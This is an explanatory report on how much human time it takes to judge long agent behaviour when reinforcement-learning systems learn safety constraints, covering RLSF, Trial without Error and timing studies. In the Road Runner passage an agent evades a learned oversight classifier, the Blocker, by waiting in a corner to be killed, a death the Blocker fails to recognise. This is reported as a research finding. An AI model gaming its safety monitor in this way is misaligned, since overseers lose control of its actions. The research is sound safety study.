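# The human effort of judging long behaviour when AI systems learn safety constraints

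## What does it mean to learn a safety constraint from human judgements?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and over many attempts shifts towards the actions that scored well. A safety constraint limits what the agent may do to raise its score. Engineers can write some constraints down directly, such as a top speed. For constraints that are hard to write down, researchers have asked people to watch what the agent did and say whether it was acceptable. A learning algorithm then infers a general rule from many such judgements. Judging takes people time, and a long stretch of behaviour usually takes longer to judge than a short one.

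*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) trains a simulated car to reach its destination quickly without driving dangerously. At each step, the state is a list of the position, heading and speed of every vehicle on the road, and the action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training changes this rule. A trajectory is the full record of states and actions from one run, and the horizon, H, is the number of steps in it. The simulated drives last 100 steps, and most of the robot tasks in the same paper last 1,000.

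The car receives a reward for progress and a separate cost for danger. The reward is ten times the distance covered up the road since the last step. The car incurs the cost by leaving the road, driving backwards, exceeding the speed limit or coming too close to another vehicle.

One could instead subtract a penalty for danger from the reward and train on the total. In an example from OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated robot tasks for safety research, a car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designers fix the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. They can instead set an acceptable collision rate and keep raising the fine during training until the car meets it. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that nobody can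 check beforehand which fine corresponds to which level of safety. A fine that is too small gives an unsafe agent, and one that is too large may give an agent that learns nothing. This fits the results for the simulated car, whose reward already included a penalty of 1 for going off the road and 100 for a collision. A policy trained on that reward alone still broke the safety rules much more often than policies trained with a separate cost.

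### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard formalism for keeping the two signals apart is the constrained Markov decision process. ("Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.) It is older than its use in AI safety: Altman's 1999 book on the subject deals, in the description of its publisher Routledge, with a single controller that has several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, write the problem in essentially this form:

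maximise over π:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

subject to:  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

The goal is to find the policy π with the highest expected total reward among those whose expected total cost is at most d, the safety budget. Here r and c are the reward and the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and E is an average over the drives that the policy would produce. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later steps count for less. If γ is 1, each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and the budget is 25, then the car may take up to 25 unsafe steps per drive on average.

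Because the budget applies to the average, a policy that commits no unsafe steps in nine drives out of ten and 200 in the tenth is within budget, with an expected cost of 20. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this kind of constraint soft. A budget of zero makes it hard, because costs cannot be negative and so no drive may contain an unsafe step. Under a soft constraint, someone who watches a single drive sees only one sample from the distribution whose mean is constrained, so neither a terrible drive nor a clean one proves whether the policy is within budget.

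*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) states that keeping reward and cost separate prevents an agent from achieving a high score through harmful behaviour. This can only hold for harms that the cost function covers. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a designer who cannot write a correct reward may be no better at writing a correct cost, in which case constraints would only move the problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that the techniques for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. They also conjecture that a learned cost will transfer between tasks more easily than a learned reward, since a rule against striking people applies whatever the robot is assembling.

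Chirra and colleagues have since found that a learned cost function can at least transfer between robots with different bodies. They inferred one from feedback on a simple robot that moves about a plane, then used it to train a four-legged robot on the same task with no further feedback. On a navigation task with a cost budget of 40, the four-legged robot's average cost was 37.3, against 40.9 for one trained on the true cost function, a difference well within the noise. The robot trained on the learned function earned slightly less reward. If this holds up more widely, the human effort behind one cost function could help train several agents.

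### Why the cost function is often unknown

A cost function for real driving would be harder to write than the one for the simulated car, which needed only four conditions. The simulated car's condition for coming too close is a formula that uses the distances to the other vehicle along the road and across it. It marks out an ellipse a little over twice as long as it is wide, which stays the same size at every speed and in all weather. Liu and colleagues point out that when drivers merge onto a real motorway, a small gap can be fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather, but they need a much larger one when traffic is fast and sparse and the weather is bad.

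Engineers can add conditions to a safety rule, but those conditions bring exceptions. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses the example of a rule against leaving the lane. A car may have to leave its lane to avoid a pothole or an animal. Time spent out of lane is easy to measure, but the same swerve is acceptable at low speed around an obstacle and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. A full set of rules would also have to cover aggressive lane changes, risky overtaking and behaviour that nobody anticipated.

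Part of the difficulty is that people disagree. Some passengers will tolerate a close merge that others find frightening, so the learned cost function may reflect the standard of whoever did the judging rather than a single correct one. Another difficulty is that experts in many settings cannot formulate the constraints they follow, which is the starting point of *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026).

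A cost function for driving must account for every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. Chirra and colleagues note that even after someone has managed to write one, evaluating it in a detailed simulator can take a prohibitive amount of computation. In that case, the best source of answers might be a slow program run on a few selected drives, with no need for a person.

Learning from people is attractive because someone who can't define dangerous driving may still recognise it. Low and colleagues rely on this when they suppose that a human could label a drive as within acceptable bounds or outside them. That assumption is plausible for a short clip, but less obviously true of a long recording with two seconds of bad driving in the middle.

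### Where the missing information can come from

An algorithm can learn a constraint from an expert's demonstrations. In the simplest methods, the agent plans the shortest route, the algorithm forbids a region that this route crosses but the expert went around, and the agent plans again. This requires an expert who can do the task, which is a problem when, say, a robot arm is built differently from a human one. It also usually requires a known reward, because many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same demonstration.

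A supervisor can also intervene while the agent is driving, by stopping the car or taking the wheel. People can instead judge recorded drives, by labelling one drive "safe" or "unsafe" or by saying which of two drives was better.

Comparisons rank drives, but they don't establish whether a policy is within its safety budget. Li and colleagues observe that two cost functions can rank every drive identically even when only one of them puts the policy within budget. Their method therefore also collects a safe-or-unsafe label for each drive. Comparisons can also mix safety with other motives, since a person may prefer a drive because it was faster. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that earlier methods of learning constraints from comparisons avoid this by collecting separate kinds of labels for the task and for safety.

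This report is about the effort of judging, where people give verdicts on behaviour, or compare examples of it, that an agent has already produced or only proposed. Judging behaviour is easier for a person than demonstrating it. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that passive feedback of this kind often carries less information than active feedback, so a learner may need a lot of it.

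Whoever judges is the evaluator, each request for a judgement is a query, and the answer is a verdict. Many experiments use a simulated evaluator instead of a person. Chirra and colleagues, for instance, used a script that answered each query from the true cost function. Such a script doesn't tire or lose its place, and it takes up no one's time, so researchers who use one can count queries but cannot measure human effort.

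### One drive at three granularities

Feedback granularity is the amount of behaviour that one verdict covers. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a spectrum that runs from a single state or action, through segments and whole episodes, to the agent's behaviour in general. Suppose the car drives for 1,000 steps and follows another vehicle too closely from step 412 to step 418. Suppose also that the evaluator makes no mistakes and applies Chirra and colleagues' rule that a stretch of driving is unsafe if any step in it is unsafe.

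| One verdict covers | Verdicts on the drive | Answers | Steps under suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 1,000 | 993 safe, 7 unsafe | 7 |
| A segment of 100 steps | 10 | 9 safe, 1 unsafe | 100 |
| The whole trajectory | 1 | 1 unsafe | 1,000 |

The last column shows the drawback of asking fewer questions. Working out which of the suspected steps made the behaviour unsafe is called credit assignment, and it gets harder as the verdicts get coarser. Fine feedback is easier to learn from, but according to the 2023 survey it is often impractical or tedious to give. Coarse feedback lets annotators see actions in context. For example, a swerve at step 300 looks reckless to anyone who hasn't seen the pothole. Partly for this reason, some methods ask for verdicts on segments, which are longer than single steps but shorter than whole trajectories. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*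 (2025) describes annotators who give a thumbs up or down to each segment of a drive, on the grounds that judging every action for safety, comfort and speed at once is onerous. *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) says that verdicts on whole trajectories may be too sparse for efficient learning.

A verdict also depends on the rule the evaluator applies. In Low and colleagues' setting, a drive is acceptable as long as its accumulated undesirability stays below some tolerance. The drive in the table is acceptable with a tolerance of 25 unsafe steps, but not under the rule that a single unsafe step makes a drive unacceptable. Evaluators who haven't agreed on a rule can therefore give contradictory labels to the same recording.

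### Steps watched, verdicts given, hours spent

Evaluator burden has at least three measures: the steps watched, the verdicts given and the hours spent. The table's second column is therefore not a full measure of human effort. Giving a single verdict on the whole drive does not take a thousand times less effort than labelling each step, because the evaluator still has to watch the drive.

The time a person spends judging does not fall in proportion to the number of verdicts, as some made-up but reasonable numbers show. Suppose the drive has 1,000 steps of a tenth of a second each, so it takes 100 seconds to watch, and each verdict takes two seconds. Judging every step then takes 35 minutes, judging ten segments takes two minutes, and judging the whole drive takes 102 seconds. Going from 1,000 verdicts to 10 saves 33 minutes, but going from 10 to 1 saves only 18 seconds, because most of the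 remaining time is spent watching the drive.

Other arrangements change these measures differently. Chirra and colleagues present the entire trajectory first and then ask about each segment. If the evaluator replays the segments, the number of steps watched doubles while the number of verdicts stays at ten. Comparing two full drives takes 2,000 steps of viewing and yields one verdict. Faster playback reduces the hours but not the number of steps or verdicts. Hours also leave out cognitive effort, which Metz and colleagues count along with time when they assess how easy a kind of feedback is to give. An hour of holding long drives in memory may well be more tiring than an hour of clicking through short ones.

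Which way of collecting judgements seems to take more effort can depend on whether we count the steps shown or the verdicts given. In one running task, Chirra and colleagues showed the simulated evaluator about 4,113 trajectories of 1,000 steps and asked for one verdict on each trajectory. In a driving task with a blocked road, they showed it about 6,242 trajectories of 100 steps and asked for a verdict on every step. The running task involved 6.6 times as many steps as the driving task, but the driving task required about 150 times as many verdicts. If a person spent a tenth of a second watching each step and two seconds giving each verdict, the running task would take roughly 117 hours and the driving task 364.

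## Why does human effort grow with the length of the behaviour?

The estimates of 117 and 364 hours are based on assumed speeds, but several research groups have timed people doing this kind of work. Their measurements give a rough idea of how the effort grows, though most come from tasks that don't involve safety.

Total effort is the average time per judgement multiplied by the number of judgements. A longer stretch of behaviour usually takes longer to judge. The number of judgements may not fall enough to offset this, even though fewer long clips than short ones fit into the same drive. An algorithm needs examples of unsafe behaviour to learn what is unsafe, and when those are rare, people have to judge a lot of safe behaviour to find each one.

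### How long one judgement takes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players without showing them the score. Contractors watched two short clips and chose the better one, and the algorithm inferred a reward function from hundreds or thousands of these choices. Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer, little more than the time needed to play both clips one after the other.

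At that speed, the human time was affordable. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took roughly five hours, or 3.6 seconds each. That time would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for one Atari training run cost about $25.

Very short clips saved less time than one might hope, because the raters took a while just to understand the situation. For longer clips, the time was a roughly linear function of the length. A simple way to write this for a clip of k steps is:

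time per clip ≈ a + b·k

Here a is the fixed cost of grasping the scene and answering, and b is the extra time per step. (Christiano and colleagues described the pattern in words and gave no values for a and b.) If an evaluator judges a whole trajectory of H steps in m equal segments, the total is:

time per trajectory ≈ a·m + b·H

Human effort grows with the length of the behaviour basically because longer behaviour takes longer to watch. The watching time, b·H, doubles when the behaviour is twice as long. Dividing the behaviour into longer segments reduces a·m because there are fewer segments, but it doesn't change b·H.

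Christiano and colleagues tried to pick the shortest clips for which comparison time grew linearly with clip length. The algorithm learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. On the robot tasks, single frames were only slightly faster to compare than short clips, and the algorithm would have needed many more comparisons to do as well. In the Atari games, people often found longer clips easier to compare because they gave more context. One agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level of Q*bert, and Christiano and colleagues suspect that its short clips were confusing to judge.

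Earlier experiments by Akrour and colleagues asked people to compare whole trajectories. Christiano and colleagues used short clips and collected about 100 times as many comparisons in less than 10 times as much human time. Each short comparison must have taken less than a tenth as long as a whole-trajectory one. If the short ones took three to five seconds, the long ones took at least 30 to 50. This ratio is rough because it comes from order-of-magnitude figures for different tasks, and it leaves out how much the algorithm learned from each answer.

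Later timings are consistent with each judgment taking some fixed amount of time regardless of clip length. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2023), people either rated one clip at a time or chose between two. They made about 14 ratings or 8.7 choices a minute, which is 4.3 seconds per rating and 6.9 per choice. A choice therefore took 1.6 times as long as a rating, though it involved twice the footage. Some of the difference may come from the type of question, since choosing between two similar clips can be slow even when both are short.

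### The cost of understanding the scene

The fixed effort of understanding the context matters most when a clip starts partway through an event, as with the swerve around a pothole that the clip doesn't show. The same problem arises when people judge summaries of a text. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), people read a passage and then compared summaries of it. Reading took an estimated 2.5 minutes and each comparison 1.5 minutes. The researchers usually asked for three comparisons per passage, which reduced the reading time to about 0.8 minutes per comparison. Showing the whole trajectory first, as Chirra and colleagues do, could similarly spread the time needed to understand a drive across several judgments.

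Previews can also add more time than people save by labelling only part of a recording. In the user study for *PREFAB* (2026), a method for reducing the work of labelling one's own emotions over time, software selected an average of 11.44 clips per task, more than half of them under six seconds long. The researchers think so many short clips probably tired participants who had no preview for context. Previews reduced the workload but increased viewing time. When the clips made up more than about half of the recording, watching the previews and labelling the clips could take longer than labelling the whole recording.

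The shortest clip that people can judge properly depends on the task. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, asked eight people to rate clips of two simulated robots: an arm that reaches for a target in episodes of 50 steps, and a one-legged robot that hops forward for up to 1,000 steps. For the hopping robot, 50-step clips were too short to judge properly, so the researchers allowed up to 200 steps. They stopped at 200 because much longer clips are harder for the learning algorithm, and did not indicate that this was the most people could judge.

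The participants rated 159 clips of the arm, 115 of the hopping robot, or both. The study took about an hour, including instructions and questionnaires, so someone who rated both sets had at most 13 seconds per clip. The five participants who answered a workload questionnaire rated the mental demand 2.29 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7. That is reassuring for clips of this length, but it is weak evidence of how people would cope with an hour of 1,000-step episodes.

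### Longer clips and more detailed answers

The clips in these experiments were short. *RoboGaze* (2026), a project on finding errors in AI-generated videos of robots handling objects, gives more recent timings for longer recordings. Seven annotators looked for errors such as a gripper passing through a cup or a robot picking up the wrong object. They weren't judging safety, but searching a longer recording for a brief fault is close to what a safety evaluator does.

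The clips lasted from 5 to 149 seconds. An annotator watched each clip once for the gist and again for possible errors, then went through each error at reduced speed to mark its start and end to a tenth of a second. The annotator also wrote a description and scored the severity. This took about 24 times as long as the clip. A minute-long clip took five to six times as long as a ten-second one.

If judging a clip involved no fixed effort, the ratio would be six. A ratio of five implies that the fixed effort equals the effort of judging two and a half extra seconds of footage. So for clips of this length, nearly all the effort grows with the length of the clip.

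The whole project took annotators 456 hours for 914 clips. The 14% of clips longer than 40 seconds took up nearly half of the labelling time. Annotators also agreed less about the errors in longer clips, so the extra time evidently didn't make up for the extra difficulty. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, two annotators scored 0.77 for clips of up to 15 seconds and 0.63 for those over 80 seconds.

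Human effort can depend even more on the detail of the answer than on the length of the clip. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. A contractor drew a curve with the mouse to show how good or bad each moment of a clip was, rather than giving a verdict. Each clip had 50 steps, which is less than a second of play. Rahtz and colleagues report that each curve took about 90 seconds, although their total of ten hours for 700 curves works out nearer to 50 seconds each.

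| What the person does | Time per second of footage |
|---|---|
| Choose the better of two short clips | 1 to 2 seconds |
| Mark, describe and score every error in a clip | about 24 seconds |
| Draw a curve that values every moment of a clip | roughly 60 to 110 seconds |

The rows come from different tasks, so the table can't isolate the effect of the type of answer annotators give. *ARM* (2026), which presents a method for training robots on long manipulation tasks, reports a more direct comparison from a controlled study with five annotators. In an eight-hour shift, an annotator could give 250 samples a simple three-way label, at about two minutes each. When annotators had to mark where each subtask began and ended, they completed 100, at nearly five minutes each.

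Which part of the work takes the most time depends on the length of the recording and the number of labels. *NeMo* (2025), a project on finding moments in videos, estimates that writing questions and answers takes longer than watching for short and medium-length videos, but that watching takes longer for long ones. People can also skip most of the footage and label isolated frames. When they did this in *Action-Agnostic Point-Level Supervision for Temporal Action Detection* (2024), the time grew almost linearly with the number of frames labelled, because most of it went into choosing the right category. The made-up timings for the 1,000-step drive followed the same pattern.

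### Do people have to watch to the end?

Some evidence goes against the linear rule. *CMI-RewardBench* (2026) timed people as they compared pieces of music. Over 8,046 samples, the correlation between audio length and listening time was only 0.279, so length accounted for about 8% of the variation. People often decided before the music ended, and they seem to have spent their time on the difficult cases.

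This probably applies only partly to safety. If one unsafe step makes a drive unsafe, the evaluator can stop watching at the first violation. When a drive has one violation that is equally likely to come at any point, the evaluator will stop halfway through on average. To judge a drive safe, however, the evaluator has to watch all of it, because a violation could come in the last second. As the agent gets better at driving safely, the evaluator therefore has to watch more drives to the end.

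For very long recordings, researchers no longer have people watch everything. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI judges, includes videos longer than a day, so the researchers used a language model to pick out the key moments for annotators. Even so, each annotator's median time was between 7 and 11 minutes, and the work took 87 hours in total. In a safety setting, this selection would help only if the model reliably included the dangerous moments.

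### A person who watches every action

The time per judgement would be a small problem if a few hundred judgements were enough. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) estimates how many might be needed when a person prevents accidents during training. The person watches the agent at every step. When the agent is about to do something catastrophic, the person blocks the action and substitutes a safe one, and the agent receives a penalty.

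Each decision about whether to block an action becomes a labelled example. After a few hours, the researchers train a classifier called the Blocker on these examples, and it takes over from the person for the rest of training. Saunders and colleagues call an action "catastrophic" if the overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even from a beginner. For example, an overseer could tolerate a car driving too slowly while it learns, but not hitting a pedestrian.

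They tried this on three Atari games. A person oversaw each game for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down so that they could keep up. In Pong, a table-tennis game, a catastrophe was the paddle going near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was the agent dying on the first level. Without oversight, agents caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game.

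With oversight there were none in Pong or Space Invaders, and the agents still learned to play well. Road Runner went less well. The rate of deaths fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, a fiftyfold improvement that still left some deaths. Dying at the right moment let the agent repeat the first level and score more points, so it had a reason to look for deaths that the Blocker would fail to recognise. An early version of the Blocker held out for 16 million frames. Then the agent discovered that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the coyote to kill it. (Some of the Blocker's weakness came from mistakes in the human labels.)

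The Blocker for Pong also worked on other agents, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. So people only had to spend that time once for that rule in that game.

### The formula for human time

Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time, C, as follows:

C = t_human × ρ × N_cat

Here t_human is the average time to process one observation, and N_cat is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs for training. ρ is the ratio of all observations to catastrophic ones, so if one observation in 50 is catastrophic, ρ is 50. The person has to label ρ × N_cat observations in total.

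In Pong, the overseer took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and the training set contained 120 catastrophes:

0.8 s × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 s, or a little over four hours

These numbers describe a beginner that blundered towards the forbidden zone all the time. After about 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to around 100,000. Suppose the overseer had started with an agent that was already this careful, perhaps because it had trained in a similar game. To collect the same 120 examples would have taken:

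0.8 s × 100,000 × 120 = 9,600,000 s, or about 110 days

That is 110 days of continuous work, or 333 eight-hour working days, to teach a classifier that a paddle shouldn't go near the bottom of the screen.

The overseer spent a little over two minutes per catastrophe with the beginner, but would have needed 22 hours per catastrophe with the careful agent. Examples of danger take longer to collect as an agent becomes safer, so the last improvements in safety may take the most human time. Saunders and colleagues point out that a more efficient learning algorithm can make this worse, because it may learn to avoid danger so quickly that the overseer sees very little of it.

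The careful Pong agent never completely stopped attempting catastrophes, so it still needed watching even once they became this rare. Saunders and colleagues traced the attempts to the agent periodically forgetting, as training went on, what it had learned about the forbidden zone. In all three games, agents that received penalties but were never blocked kept causing catastrophes.

Saunders and colleagues imagined a rule against walking off ledges in Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms. The algorithms of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch all those frames, or two and a half years at the speed of the Pong overseer. They concluded that their scheme, as it stood, would not scale to such games.

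### Why coarser verdicts don't solve the problem

Saunders and colleagues' overseer labelled single steps. Judging longer stretches might avoid the multiplication by ρ, because it would require fewer verdicts. The careful Pong agent attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, or once in 100 episodes, so an episode lasted about 1,000 frames. An evaluator who judged whole episodes would give about 100 verdicts for each attempted catastrophe instead of 100,000.

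That evaluator would still have to watch 100,000 frames. At the tenth of a second per step assumed earlier, watching alone would take 2.8 hours per violation. This is far less than 22 hours, but it still grows in proportion to ρ. So long behaviour and rare violations both make the evaluator spend more time watching an agent do nothing wrong.

Human effort also depends on how late the danger occurs. In all three games, the catastrophes could happen right at the start. Saunders and colleagues expect that the labour would have increased by orders of magnitude if the overseer had to wait until the agent reached the second level of Road Runner. A robot that drops a glass only at the end of a long task would pose the same problem, because each example would require most of a trajectory.

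Some of the formula's simplifications make the problem look smaller than it is. It treats the time per observation as fixed. This was reasonable for the three games because Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, so the overseer just had to see one coming. Other failures begin much earlier. A Pong player may lose a point because of a mistake made hundreds of frames before. To label such a mistake, a person has to review a longer stretch of play and understand the game, so t_human would probably rise along with ρ. The number of examples needed also depends on the rule. A hundred and twenty were enough to teach a rule against entering a strip of the screen, but the varied deaths in Road Runner required more than the overseer had collected.

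The formula also overstates the effort by assuming that every safe observation takes the same time to judge, when a person could often check an empty road at a glance. Saunders and colleagues suggest letting the overseer take breaks while the agent is far from danger, but the algorithm that decides when to call the overseer back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

### Keeping violations frequent

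Because ρ is the term that grows so sharply, researchers have looked for ways to limit it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) used the same formula for simulated robots that had to avoid an obstacle or stay between two barriers. They hid the collision penalty during the oversight phase so that the agent would not learn to avoid collisions too soon. They also sometimes started the agent right beside the obstacle. The oversight took about three hours for the simpler robots and five for a four-legged one.

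Those totals assume that each label takes about 0.1 seconds, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the simplicity of the judgement. At that speed, a person could give 108,000 labels in three hours. Saunders and colleagues had treated 0.1 seconds as a lower limit on the time a human needs. That speed is believable if the person watches a continuous stream and reacts only to exceptions, but not if each step needs a separate decision. In a survey for *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning Agent with EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), people who had watched a game at different speeds rated their comfort at 5.4 out of 7 with 1.5 seconds between moves and 3.9 with half a second. For labelling by hand, they preferred 1.5 to 3 seconds. At 1.5 seconds each, 108,000 labels would take 45 hours.

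Starting the agent beside the danger works when the researchers control the simulator and already know where the danger is. They may not know this when nobody has managed to write down the constraint.

Rahtz and colleagues showed people dangerous behaviour without waiting for the agent to do it. Contractors first explored the arena while trying to stay safe, and the researchers trained a neural network on the recordings to predict what the agent would see after any sequence of actions. The researchers then used this learned simulator to produce clips of imagined behaviour, including falls from the edge, and one contractor judged the clips. For the last 200 clips, the researchers searched for behaviour that the current reward model rated as especially good or bad. Training this way involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than a standard algorithm, and most of the rest were the contractors'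 own mistakes while exploring.

In an arena with three apples and an edge, people spent 160 hours exploring to teach the simulator what the world looks like, and only ten hours judging what was dangerous in it.

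## How can one verdict on a segment replace a verdict on every step?

An unsafe verdict on a whole drive doesn't identify which steps were unsafe, but training still needs a cost for each step. Chirra and colleagues designed an algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), that works out these costs from such coarse verdicts.

RLSF alternates between collecting judgements and training. The agent first completes a batch of trajectories with its current policy, and the evaluator judges the ones that contain enough unfamiliar states. A small neural network, the classifier, then learns from all the verdicts so far to estimate how likely any pair of state and action is to be safe. RLSF gives a step a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half and 0 otherwise. It then improves the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm that adjusts the penalty for unsafe steps during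 training to bring the policy's cost within a budget that the designers must supply.

### Bags of steps

In RLSF, as in the earlier examples, the evaluator watches the whole trajectory and then marks a segment of k steps unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. Evaluators could instead count the unsafe steps or use their own judgement, but Chirra and colleagues thought this would make their answers less consistent.

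Under this rule, a safe verdict is much more informative than an unsafe one, because it means every step in the segment was safe, whereas an unsafe verdict means only that at least one step was unsafe.

Machine-learning researchers call this problem multiple-instance learning. The learner receives labels for bags of items and has to work out which items are responsible for each label. Suppose we know which employees can open a storeroom and which keys each of them carries. If an employee can't open it, none of their keys fits the lock. If an employee can, at least one key fits, and we have to compare key rings to find out which. In RLSF, the segments are the key rings, the steps are the keys, and an unsafe step is a key that fits.

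Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) had already applied this idea to rewards in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*. Each trajectory was a bag labelled with its total reward, and the learner had to infer the reward of each step. Their models also allow a person's opinion of a step to depend on what happened earlier. RLSF does not allow for this, because its classifier uses only the current state and action. That is enough for a rule against leaving a marked area, but the classifier could misjudge a car that is still out of its lane because of a pothole it has just passed, unless the state includes the pothole.

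### Why the textbook method fails on long segments

Let pₜ be the classifier's estimate of the probability that step t is safe. A segment is safe only if all k of its steps are, so the estimated probability that the evaluator will call it safe is

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

The textbook method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the classifier to make the verdicts that the evaluator actually gave as probable as possible. Training does this by minimising a number called the loss. Each segment adds the following amount to it:

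−log P, if the verdict was "safe"

−log(1 − P), if the verdict was "unsafe"

This works well for single steps, but P approaches zero for long segments. If the classifier gives each of 500 steps a 99% probability of being safe, then P is 0.99 to the power of 500, or about 0.007, so the classifier predicts that the segment is almost certainly unsafe.

If the evaluator marks this segment unsafe, the prediction was right, so the loss is close to zero and training barely changes the classifier, even though the classifier cannot locate the hazard. The correction to each step's estimate is about 15,000 times smaller than if the evaluator had marked that one step unsafe.

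The problem is even worse at the start of training. An untrained classifier might rate every step at about one half, and one half to the power of 500 has 150 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. Unsafe verdicts would have practically no effect, while each safe verdict would add up corrections from all 500 steps. When Chirra and colleagues tried a few rounds of training with this loss, the corrections started out very large and then quickly vanished or exploded.

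### Copying the verdict to every step

RLSF avoids the problem with a surrogate loss, meaning an easier quantity to minimise in place of the intended one. For an unsafe segment, the likelihood uses 1 − P, the probability that at least one step is unsafe. The surrogate replaces this with the probability that all of them are:

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₖ)

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the loss for an unsafe segment becomes

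−log(1 − p₁) − log(1 − p₂) − … − log(1 − pₖ)

This loss is the same as if the evaluator had marked every step in the segment unsafe individually. RLSF copies the segment's verdict to each of its steps, mixes the steps from all segments together, and trains an ordinary classifier on random batches of them. It never multiplies hundreds of probabilities, and training stays stable even when each verdict covers a whole trajectory.

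Many of the copied labels are wrong. In the earlier example, the drive is unsafe from step 412 to step 418, so an evaluator who judges 100-step segments will mark one segment unsafe. RLSF then labels all 100 steps in that segment unsafe, and 93 of those labels are wrong.

If each step takes its segment's label and the evaluator makes no errors, the only wrong labels are on safe steps marked "unsafe". An unsafe step always gets the label "unsafe", because it makes any segment that contains it unsafe. A safe step gets "safe" from some segments and "unsafe" from others. Chirra and colleagues reason that with enough examples a classifier should be able to tell safe steps from unsafe ones.

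Three propositions in their paper describe how well this works. The first is that the surrogate loss is never smaller than the likelihood loss, because it can't be more probable that all the steps are unsafe than that at least one is. Reducing the surrogate loss therefore lowers an upper limit on the likelihood loss, but that limit can be far above the likelihood loss itself. For the 500 steps rated 99% safe, an unsafe verdict gives a likelihood loss of 0.007 and a surrogate loss of about 2,300.

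Proposition 2 gives the estimate that minimises the surrogate loss. For a particular state and action, let d_g measure how often they occur in segments with a safe verdict, and d_b how often they occur in segments with an unsafe one. They contribute this much to the loss:

−d_g log p − d_b log(1 − p)

Setting the derivative to zero gives d_g/p = d_b/(1 − p), and therefore

p* = d_g / (d_g + d_b)

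So the best estimate is the share of a step's appearances that fall in safe segments. RLSF uses a cutoff of one half, so it marks a step unsafe when d_b is larger than d_g.

Proposition 3 shows that a policy's inferred cost exceeds its true cost by the expected discounted number of visits to safe steps where d_b is larger than d_g. A truly unsafe step never appears in a safe segment, so its estimate is zero and RLSF never misses it. RLSF therefore only ever overestimates a policy's cost, and a policy within budget on the inferred costs is also within budget on the true ones.

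This guarantee holds only if the evaluator never misses a violation, the feedback covers every state, and the classifier reaches the exact optimum for each state. A neural network has to give similar estimates to similar states, so it could rate a hazard as safe because the hazard resembles many harmless situations.

### A safe step that looks dangerous

Suppose every drive begins with the car leaving a parking space (step A), which is harmless, and in 60% of drives the car later runs a red light (step B). There are no other hazards, and the evaluator gives one verdict on each whole drive.

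In 100 drives, A (leaving a parking space) appears in 40 safe drives and 60 unsafe ones. Its estimate is 40/100, or 0.4, which is below the cutoff, so RLSF labels it unsafe. If the car ran the red light in only 40% of drives, A's estimate would be 0.6 and RLSF would label it safe. RLSF would also label A safe if the evaluator judged each drive in two halves, split between A and B.

| Drives that contain B | What one verdict covers | Estimate for A | Inferred cost of A |
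|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Whole drive | 0.4 | 1 (wrong) |
| 40% | Whole drive | 0.6 | 0 |
| 60% | Half a drive, cut between A and B | 1.0 | 0 |

The estimate for B is zero in every row, so RLSF always recognises the real hazard.

RLSF wrongly labels a safe step as unsafe whenever more than half of the step's appearances are in unsafe segments, and this becomes more likely as segments get longer. Suppose each of the other steps in a segment has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe. RLSF would then label a typical safe step correctly only if segments were at most 69 steps long. With a 0.1% chance, the limit would be 693 steps. Real violations tend to come in runs, so at the same overall rate of unsafe steps, more segments are entirely safe and segments can be longer.

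### Does more data help?

Chirra and colleagues expect shorter segments or more data to reduce these errors, though only single-step segments are guaranteed to remove them. The example supports their expectation about shorter segments if the cut falls in the right place, but the argument for more data is weaker.

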